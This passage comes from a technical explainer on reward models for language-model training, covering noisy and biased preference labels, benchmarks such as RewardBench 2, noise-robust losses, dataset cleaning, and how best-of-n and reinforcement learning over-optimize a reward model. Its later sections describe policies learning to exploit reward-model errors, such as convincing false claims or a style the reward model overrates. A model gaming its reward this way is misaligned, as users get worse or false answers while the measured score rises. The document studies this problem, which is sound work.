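A still scores higher than B in every row. With enough data, random mistakes don't change which answer scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but they make strong preferences harder to distinguish. The true gaps at 90% and 99% differ by 2.4, but the learned gaps differ by only 0.4. An answer with a dangerous error may therefore score only slightly below one with a moderate fault.

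The reward gaps stop growing because some labels are flipped. If everyone prefers A and nobody makes mistakes, the loss keeps falling as the gap in A's favor grows. With 16% of labels flipped, the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.44 at a gap of 1.66. Increasing the gap to 3 raises the average loss to 0.53, because the added loss on the flipped labels exceeds the reduction on the correct ones.

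Random mistakes also reduce how much each label reveals about the gap between two answers. For closely matched answers, a label with error rate $e$ carries $(1-2e)^2$ as much information about the gap as an error-free label. When $e$ is 0.16, that is 46%, so a developer would need about 2.2 times as many pairs to estimate the gap equally well. If $e$ is known, the loss can correct for the mistakes, but it can't restore the lost information.

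All of this assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair and in both directions. A bias that annotators share works differently, because it adds a fixed amount $b$ to one answer's apparent quality:

$$\text{learned gap} = \text{true gap} + b$$

Suppose answer A deserves a score 1 point higher than answer B, but annotators favor B's length as if it were worth 1.5 points. The model then learns a gap of −0.5, so it scores B higher and predicts that 62% of people will choose B. More labels with the same bias make the estimate more precise but don't correct the order. Rosset and colleagues' model trained on upvotes may be a real example, since its rankings matched annotators' choices less often than chance.

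A reward model that has learned its annotators' bias will appear accurate when tested on more labels from the same annotators, because those labels have the same bias.

### Reward model benchmarks in 2026

A benchmark can expose a shared bias if its correct answers don't depend on the annotators' taste. RM-Bench does this by varying the style of right and wrong answers. The right answer has the more appealing style in its easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in its hard pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results for several models, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove bias from reward models, also uses them for comparison.

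| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 97.0% | 86.5% |

The first two models, from 2024, do worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so they often score an answer with better style above one with better substance. The third, from 2025, is much smaller but largely avoids this problem.

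The original RewardBench is no longer very informative. The best models score above 95%, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that improvements from about 80% to more than 90% didn't reliably carry over to other benchmarks. Some of the labels also came from GPT-4. On difficult chat questions, Wang and colleagues' best model was within 2.2 points of a leading rival when the labels came from people, but 11 to 19 points behind when they came from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rival was trained on GPT-4's judgements.

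Overlap between training and test data is another problem. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one popular reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. A maintainer of RewardBench told Wang and colleagues about 42 overlapping prompts in their data, but removing them lowered their model's score by only 0.4 points.

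Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the first RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. A separate category tests ties, where several answers are equally correct. For a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", the model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly favouring red over green.

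Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 led with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. The Skywork model scored 84.6% on factual accuracy but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". A version trained on more data later reached 86.5% overall.

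Newer language models do well when they compare only two answers at a time. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several this way, using RewardBench 2 and two sets of human preferences.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, in pairs | HelpSteer3 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85.3% | 72.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 92.6% | 76.0% | 64.7% |
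| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 93.1% | 79.9% | 68.7% |

The three larger models, all from 2025, score close to the maximum on RewardBench 2 but far below it on PPE-Preference, where they beat a very small model by only two to eight points. Disagreement among people probably explains much of this.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI agents carried out a task better, which remains difficult. The best LLM judge scored 70.0%, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.2%. Open reward models scored between 49% and 57%, close to chance, when judging whether an agent was right to refuse an unsafe request.

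### Does a better score produce a better policy?

Developers use benchmarks to choose a reward model before a full training run, so a high score is useful only if it predicts better answers from the trained model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

How well a RewardBench 2 score predicts a reward model's performance depends on how the developer uses the model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, each choosing from 16 answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and other areas. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. A high correlation makes sense because the benchmark also requires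 the reward model to pick the best of several finished answers.

In reinforcement learning, however, a higher-scoring reward model did not always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, an early version of the open model Tulu 3, with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones barely improved the policy because they were built from a different version of Llama than the policy was. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

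*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) explains mathematically why a reward model's accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy writes the mediocre answer far more often than the excellent one. Even with perfect scores, training first makes the mediocre answer more likely because it comes up more. Soon the policy writes almost nothing else, and the excellent answer is so rare that progress stalls. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy would reach the excellent one sooner. Such an error lowers benchmark accuracy but helps training. Errors about answers that the policy almost never writes make little difference to training.

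Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. A revised measure, which ignores mistakes about answers that score below the policy's average, usually predicted improvement better but was still unreliable. They measured improvement with another reward model, so that model's errors may explain some of the weak correlation, although tests with a GPT judge showed similar trends.

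A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing. The two had nearly the same accuracy on RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%) and on two other benchmarks. But when Lai and colleagues used each model to train the same policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward kept rising.

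The difference may come from the models' reasons for their choices. In one of the paper's examples, someone says their presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a few suggestions, and the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. A reward model might correctly choose the first but give its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

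Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them, so these percentages partly measure agreement with Gemini. Two reward models are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse. But Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B to give matching reasons as well as correct choices. Its share of mismatched reasons fell to 14.6%, its accuracy rose to 92.0%, and the policies trained with this method improved across science, programming and general tasks.

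## Finding, down-weighting and correcting unreliable labels

Wrong labels look like any others, so every method for handling them relies on an assumption about how mistakes arise or can be detected. A method may assume that mistakes are random, that comparing similar answers will reveal them, or that a language model can recognize them. If the assumption is false, the method can remove good labels or strengthen a bias that annotators share.

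### Selecting pairs by agreement

A simple remedy is to have several people label each pair and keep the pairs on which they agree. The filters in HelpSteer2-Preference worked this way and seemed to help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested whether the pairs with the highest agreement make the best training set. It used an existing dataset of about 65,000 judgements, each comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. Summaries are shorter than most long-form answers but, like them, have no single correct version. On one pair, 22 people split 11 to 11, while on another all 22 chose the same summary.

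Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from the pairs with more than one annotator: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced spread, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The balanced set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst. They suggest that the high-agreement set did less well than the balanced one because people agree when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality.

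They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
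| Balanced spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The balanced set did best on coherence and relevance but far worse than the high-agreement set on factual consistency. This would be a poor tradeoff for explanations, where a false claim usually matters more than awkward structure. The random set had the highest average across the four columns. The study gives good reason not to train only on contested pairs and some reason to keep difficult ones, but little reason to prefer a carefully balanced set to a random one. Gooding and Mansoor also note that their random and balanced sets were similar.

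Annotators can also discuss comparisons with one another. In the project that produced the summary data, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion can raise agreement by revealing a mistake that one person missed or by leading people to defer to a confident colleague.

Reducing several votes to a majority label also discards information, because a 2-to-1 vote then counts the same as a 3-to-0 vote. For two closely matched answers, the majority of three votes carries three-quarters as much information about the score gap as the three separate votes do.

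### Keeping the strength of a preference

A soft label keeps the split. It replaces "A preferred" with a probability $q$ that A is better, such as the share of annotators who chose A. If A leads by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-q \log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta) - (1-q) \log \text{sigmoid}(-\Delta)$$

If $q$ is the share of annotators who prefer response A, the cross-entropy loss with $q$ as the label is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability that A is preferred equals $q$. When two of three annotators choose A, a Bradley-Terry reward model is therefore trained towards a score gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ between the two responses, whereas training on the majority vote alone would push the scores apart without limit.

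When only one annotator labels each pair, a developer can turn the stated strength of the preference into a probability. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a scheme that uses 65% for "negligibly better", 75% for "slightly better", 85% for "better" and 95% for "significantly better". These probabilities correspond to score gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94. They object that someone has to make these numbers up, as with the margins and weights in other losses.

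Their own method, an ordinal model, learns from the data how large a gap each label represents. It divides the possible gaps into seven intervals, from "B much better" to "A much better", and learns where the boundaries lie. The probability of a label whose interval runs from $l$ to $u$ is

$$P(\text{label}) = \text{sigmoid}(u - \Delta) - \text{sigmoid}(l - \Delta)$$

Suppose the boundaries lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on either side of zero, and A's score is 1 higher than B's. The model then predicts "A much better" 12% of the time, "A better" 26%, "A slightly better" 24%, a tie 20%, and some preference for B 18%. A tie label is therefore unsurprising and changes the scores only a little.

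Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on each of two HelpSteer datasets. Averaged over the six combinations, the ordinal model scored 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for the scaled loss, 75.4% for the margin loss and 73.8% for soft labels. It scored highest in only three of the six combinations, so its advantage is modest.

They put more weight on the size of the models' errors on RewardBench. When the ordinal model ranked a pair wrongly, the wrong answer scored 0.5 higher on average, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But scores have no fixed scale, and the ordinal method includes a penalty that keeps its boundaries, and therefore its gaps, small. The analysis covers only wrongly ranked pairs, so it doesn't show whether the gaps on correctly ranked pairs shrank too.

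One experiment tested the effect of noise by either moving a training label one step up or down the seven-point scale or replacing it with one of the seven labels at random.

| Share of labels changed | RewardBench, moved one step | RewardBench, replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

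Moving a label one step can at most turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, so it never reverses a preference. The middle column therefore shows that the model is robust to annotators who exaggerate or understate their preferences. This is useful when labels come from suppliers with different habits, as they did for HelpSteer3.

The random column is closer to the damage careless annotators do. Three of the seven labels favour the original winner, so replacing half the labels at random reverses only about 21% of the preferences. WebGPT's estimated error rate of 16% would therefore fall between the 25% and 50% rows. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test the other losses on the corrupted labels, so the results can't show whether the ordinal model is more robust to noise than models trained with those losses.

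### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive a loss that, on average, cancels the effect of labels reversed by mistake. It assumes that every label has the same probability $e$ of being reversed, whatever the question. They present the loss for DPO and show that it also works for reward models.

Let $\ell(\Delta) = -\log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta)$ be the ordinary loss when the labelled winner leads by $\Delta$. The corrected loss $f$ should have the same average on noisy labels as $\ell$ has on correct ones. If the true winner leads by $\Delta$, the label is right with probability $1-e$, which costs $f(\Delta)$, and wrong with probability $e$, which costs $f(-\Delta)$. So

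$$(1-e)\,f(\Delta) + e\,f(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta)$$

The same must hold when the true winner trails by $\Delta$:

$$(1-e)\,f(-\Delta) + e\,f(\Delta) = \ell(-\Delta)$$

Multiplying the upper equation by $1-e$ and the lower one by $e$, then subtracting, removes $f(-\Delta)$ and leaves

$$f(\Delta) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) - e\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2e}$$

If $e = 0.16$ and the true winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's, the corrected loss is 0.08 for a correct label and 1.55 for a reversed one. Weighted by how often each label occurs, the average is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

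Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, after reversing 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. On a sentiment classifier, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, while a version corrected for label errors averaged 0.99, as high as training on clean labels. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The researchers knew the error rate because they had set it themselves, and a positive tone is much easier to learn than what makes a good explanation. They also show that with 40% of labels reversed, the method needs roughly 25 times as many pairs to offer the same guarantee as with clean labels.

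Two alternatives also use a constant rate. Smoothing treats every label as a soft label with $q = 1-e$. The noisy likelihood instead includes possible mistakes in the predicted probability of the label:

$$-\log\bigl[(1-e)\,\text{sigmoid}(\Delta) + e\,\text{sigmoid}(-\Delta)\bigr]$$

The following table shows how strongly one label pushes the scores apart when $e$ is 0.16. A negative number means training pulls them back together.

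| Loss | Labelled winner leads by 3 | Scores equal | Labelled winner trails by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Smoothed | −0.11 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Corrected | 0.28 | 0.74 | 1.19 |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The corrected loss has a larger gradient on every label, including the wrong ones, and depends on the correct labels outnumbering them. The size of its gradient with respect to the reward gap never falls below 0.24, so on a pair with a single label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A large model that can memorize individual pairs could keep lowering the loss this way. The noisy likelihood gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a confident prediction, which helps if the annotator was careless but hurts if the annotator was the only one to notice a false claim.

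### When mistakes depend on the pair

Annotators make more mistakes on some questions than on others. Suppose careful annotators would prefer the better answer 90% of the time on every pair in a dataset. Sixty per cent of the pairs are easy, 35% are hard, and in the remaining 5% the worse answer contains a convincing false claim. The average error rate is about 16%, so the developer corrects for a 16% error rate on every pair.

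| Kind of pair | Actual error rate | Labels favouring the better answer | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 88% | 106% |
| Hard | 30% | 66% | 74% |
| Convincing false claim | 80% | 26% | 15% |

On easy pairs, the correction overshoots to a preference probability of 106%, which is impossible, so training pushes the two answers' scores apart without limit. It undercorrects hard pairs. When most annotators believed a false claim, it treats the few who noticed the error as mistaken and strengthens the preference for the wrong answer.

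In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate error rate $e$ for each pair of answers. Their method uses the noisy likelihood and predicts $e$ from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. Training alternates between improving these estimates and improving the policy. If the estimated error rate exceeds 50%, the method can reverse the label. Xu, Ye and colleagues also prove that the noisy likelihood leads to the right preferences, given enough data and accurate error rates.

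Researchers reversed some of the labels in UltraFeedback, tested a small model on the dataset, and measured how often the model picked the preferred answer in clean test pairs.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Constant correction | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The constant correction helped a little when 20% of the labels were reversed, but when 40% were reversed it did worse than no correction. The reversals hardly affected the method with separate rates, but the test suited it. Xu, Ye and colleagues chose which labels to reverse with a randomly generated rule based on the same kinds of features as their method. Although they gave the method only the lengths in these tests, it could still learn much of the rule. Real annotators' mistakes may be harder to predict. With no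 added reversals, the method picked the preferred answer more often than ordinary DPO did, but an LLM judge rated the answers it wrote no better.

It is also impossible to tell mistakes from real disagreement using the labels alone, even with better features. If 66% of labels favour A, careful annotators might prefer A 66% of the time and none of the labels might be wrong, or they might prefer it 90% of the time and 30% of the labels might be wrong. A method that uses length to predict mistakes may therefore treat a sincere preference for short answers as an error.

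### Leaving out suspect labels

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues developed, doesn't need an error rate for each label. It looks for labels that conflict with those of similar answers and leaves them out of training. It works on labels for single answers, such as "helpful" or "not helpful", and repeats these steps:

1. A fixed language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists.
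2. The reward model predicts a score for every answer.
3. The method calculates a cost for matching each label with each prediction. The cost is low if the two texts are similar and the label is close to the predicted score.
4. It finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the data, such as 80%, and leaves the rest unmatched.
5. The reward model learns only from the matched labels.

Suppose 20 answers explain tides in nearly the same way, and annotators call 19 of them helpful and one unhelpful. The predictions for all the similar answers are high, so the unhelpful label matches them poorly and the method will probably leave it out. This kind of matching is called optimal transport, after the problem of moving goods from suppliers to buyers at the lowest total cost.

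Pan and colleagues reversed training labels in three datasets and compared SelectiveRM with 15 other methods for handling noisy labels. They measured how much of the variation in the unaltered test labels each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 8.7% | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 39.5% | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.2% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

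Other methods also achieve most of the gain over ordinary training. On HelpSteer, leaving out labels without comparing the texts reached 27.9%, and comparing the texts while keeping every label reached 25.9%. In these tests, Pan and colleagues trained only a small network on top of an existing reward model, whose numerical description of an answer presumably already reflected human preferences. Suspect labels may be harder to identify without such a model to start from.

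The method also requires choosing how many labels to leave out. The best share to keep was roughly one minus the error rate. The researchers controlled that rate, but a developer with real data would have to estimate it.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels fit their surroundings better than wrong ones do, and that systematic errors could break this assumption. Correct labels that reflect a minority view break it too. Suppose annotators rate 100 similar, detailed explanations. Eighty call the explanation they read helpful, and 20 call it unhelpful because they wanted something shorter. If the method keeps 80% of the labels, its best solution is to drop exactly those 20. The reward model is then trained as if every reader liked detail.

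*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a similar loss in a dataset where annotators labelled posts as hateful or merely offensive. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes classifiers too confident on contested posts. The paper suggests only as a hypothesis that this extends to reward models, and notes that a 2-to-1 vote might just mean that one annotator misread the post.

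### Skywork-Reward-V2: cleaning 40 million pairs

Language models can check far more labels than people can. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, used a relatively small number of human checks to guide models in checking the rest, and kept 26 million pairs.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, a language model described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user would want, and how to judge the answers. Human annotators checked these notes and labelled some of the pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult chatbots, but the final decision was theirs. Each round then had three steps:

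1. The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
2. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong, it retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. It retrieved fewer if the reward model was right, especially if it was confident.
3. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combined their choices.

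The second stage used no new human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the team did not relabel the pair. Otherwise, language models judged it again, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-checked pairs alone. As a further filter, the team kept a pair only if its existing label matched the choice of this separate model and the choice of either the language models or the best reward model.

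To see which parts of this process mattered, the team compared several ways of cleaning the same sample of pairs in the first round. Cleaning by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human cleaning raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the language models human-labelled examples added 0.9 points. The paper doesn't make clear whether that gain came on top of the human cleaning or only on top of the models' own labels, so we can't tell whether the combination beat people working alone. The combination can, however, label millions of pairs, which is too many for people to label alone.

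How the people worked mattered as much as having people at all.

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, with the language model's notes | 1.1 |
| The same, with search engines and other tools | 3.2 |

The team used a different sample of pairs for each row, and reward models trained on the three samples differed by up to 0.6 points before any cleaning, so the gain of 0.4 is too small to interpret, unlike the gain of 3.2. Asking another person to read two answers and choose may do little to clean a dataset, while asking that person to look up the claims can help a lot.

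The team also took pairs from the 14 million it had rejected, swapped the winner and loser, and added them to the training data. The average score of its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels shouldn't help, so many of the rejected labels were probably wrong by the benchmarks' standards.

Those standards are also the main reason for caution. Like the original RewardBench, most of these benchmarks can't show whether a dataset has lost its minority preferences. Agreement with an earlier reward model is a weak test because a label that reflects that model's biases will pass. The cleaning may have hurt performance on RewardBench 2's questions with several equally good answers, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.2%, against 90.6% for the best rival. That rival was much larger, though, so its size may explain the gap instead.

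### Predicting disagreement instead of removing it

When careful annotators disagree because they want different things, cleaning the data cannot produce a single right label. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict how opinions would vary. Their mean-variance model gives each answer a bell curve, with an average and a spread, rather than a single score. A difference of less than 0.5 between two answers' rewards counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Training adjusts the curves so that the predicted shares of these labels match annotators' choices.

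These models recognized contested pairs somewhat better than Bradley–Terry models did. Zhang and colleagues' version matched individual choices 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 53% to 57% for an earlier kind of mean-variance model, which learns only from which answer won.

Choices alone also can't determine the spread in people's views. A 60% preference for A could mean that A is slightly better on average and views hardly vary, or that A is much better on average but views vary widely. For example, a lead of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 gives the same 60% as a lead of 1 with a combined spread of 4. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves the ambiguity by adding rough quality labels for single answers, which fix the scale.

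A bell curve also has only one peak, so it cannot represent opinions that may split into two groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 and found that they often formed separate clusters or split between low and high scores, instead of scattering around an average. Its reward model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and it did so more often for answers that people disagreed about more.

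Other methods learn separate preferences for different groups. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Chua and colleagues point out that such methods can still select one answer when several would be acceptable.

### One pair, two audiences

Suppose someone asks what causes inflation. Answer A explains four causes in 300 words, and answer B explains the most common one in 80. 90% of economists prefer A because it is more complete, but only 30% of laypeople do, because the rest prefer the shorter answer. If one annotator in ten is an economist and the others are laypeople, 36% of labels favour A.

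| Method | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, or soft labels | B leads by 0.58 |
| Majority of three annotators | B leads by 0.87 |
| Loss corrected for 16% errors | B leads by 0.88 |
| Separate scores for each group | A leads by 2.20 for economists; B leads by 0.85 for laypeople |

The majority vote and the corrected loss both increase B's lead by treating part of the support for A as noise, even though nobody in this example made a mistake. A filter that requires unanimous labels would usually drop the pair. If someone adapted SelectiveRM to comparisons, it might discard many of the labels in A's favour, provided similar pairs had similar votes. A model that predicts a distribution could show that opinions are divided, but not who holds which opinion.

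Separate scores describe the annotators best, but the developer still has to decide whose score to use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about detailed answers, which suit one user and seem too long to another. The economists' preference is probably the better guide for an economics student preparing for an exam, but probably not for someone who has just read the word in a headline. A chatbot often can't tell which of them is asking, but it could give the short answer and offer to explain the other causes.

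The laypeople may also have preferred B partly because they didn't know that it left out three causes. In that case their labels count as noise here, since they would choose differently if they knew more, and a separate score for laypeople would preserve the mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how far a label reflects a stable preference before deciding how to combine it with others. The developer could tell some of the laypeople what B omits and ask them to choose again. If most switch to A, the economists' labels are a better guide to what laypeople want than the laypeople's own first choices.

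## Training the answering model against the reward model

Developers can use a finished reward model to pick the best of several answers, or to score answers during reinforcement learning, which changes the answering model itself. Both methods search for high-scoring answers, and they also find ones that the reward model overrates.

### Best-of-n and the drift penalty

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training, but it makes each reply more expensive, since best-of-64 means writing 64 answers and throwing 63 away.

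Reinforcement learning moves most of that cost into training. WebGPT's team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm. The policy received the reward model's score at the end of each answer and a penalty at every token for drifting from the model trained on human demonstrations. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

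The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. For a single answer, this logarithm is a sum over tokens, so developers can apply the KL penalty token by token. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more probable than the starting model did, the sum is about 10. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.04, the answer then has to score about 0.4 higher to offset the penalty.

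The choice of $\beta$ matters a lot. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the policy that best satisfies the objective multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{1/\beta}$, compared with the starting policy. This factor is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A small error in the scores can therefore determine what the policy writes when the penalty is weak.

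Best-of-n drifts too, although nobody changes the model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 3.2 for best-of-64 and only 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

### WebGPT's results

The largest WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters. People compared its answers with several alternatives, and a tie counted as half a win.

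| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
| Best-of-64 against imitation alone | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against imitation alone | 58% |

Nakano and colleagues put more weight on WebGPT's 56% preference rate against human demonstrators than on its 69% rate against Reddit answers. The demonstrators had used the same browser and followed similar criteria, and their answers included references that a judge could check. Reddit users often write short, low-effort replies, which judges can recognize by their style. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed WebGPT's citations and hired new contractors with minimal instructions, in case the team's detailed criteria didn't match what ordinary readers want.

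But the judges behind the 56% figure followed the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training labels, so they would have shared any bias the model had learned. The 69% figure mostly avoids this problem.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, 68% corresponds to a lead of 0.75 over imitation and 58% to a lead of 0.32, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning from the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons:

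- Best-of-64 uses far more computation per question.
- Web searches are unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model can judge what it found in hindsight.
- Most of the reward model's training answers came from imitation and best-of-n, so its scores may be more reliable on such answers than on those of a policy changed by reinforcement learning.
- Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, and best-of-n has almost none.

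Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n was hardly better than best-of-n alone. This may be because both optimize against the same reward model, or because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from. The team didn't run experiments to separate these explanations. Carefully tuning the imitation model closed much of the gap the team had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning, so a comparison with a poorly tuned starting model can exaggerate the benefit of preference data.

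### How selection magnifies errors

A reward model's score reflects both an answer's true quality and some error, part of which comes from wrong labels. The errors may average to zero across all answers, but they don't among the highest-scoring ones, because an answer is more likely to score highly if its error raises its score.

In the simplest case, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton analyse, quality and error are unrelated and both follow bell curves. The expected gain in quality is then a fixed share of the gain in score:

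$$\text{quality gain} = \text{score gain} \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Suppose the two vary equally, and measure both in standard deviations of quality.

| Answers sampled | Score above average | True quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

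In every row, half of the apparent improvement is error. True quality still rises, so training with this kind of error is less efficient but never makes the answers worse.

Errors that reward a particular fault do more damage. Suppose that 1% of the policy's answers contain a convincing false claim, that most annotators missed such claims, and that the reward model therefore scores these answers above all others. A user shown one random answer sees such a claim 1% of the time. With best-of-16, at least one candidate contains such a claim 15% of the time, and the reward model picks that candidate. With best-of-64, this happens 47% of the time. A fault this rare might barely affect results on a benchmark of ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning can make the fault more common than best-of-n does, because each high score makes the policy more likely to write such claims, until they appear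 in almost every answer.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization is training or selection that keeps raising the reward model's score after real quality has stopped improving. Measuring it takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They could then optimize a policy against a small model and score the result with the gold one.

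The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. At twice that distance the answers are no better than the starting model's, and beyond that they are worse. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

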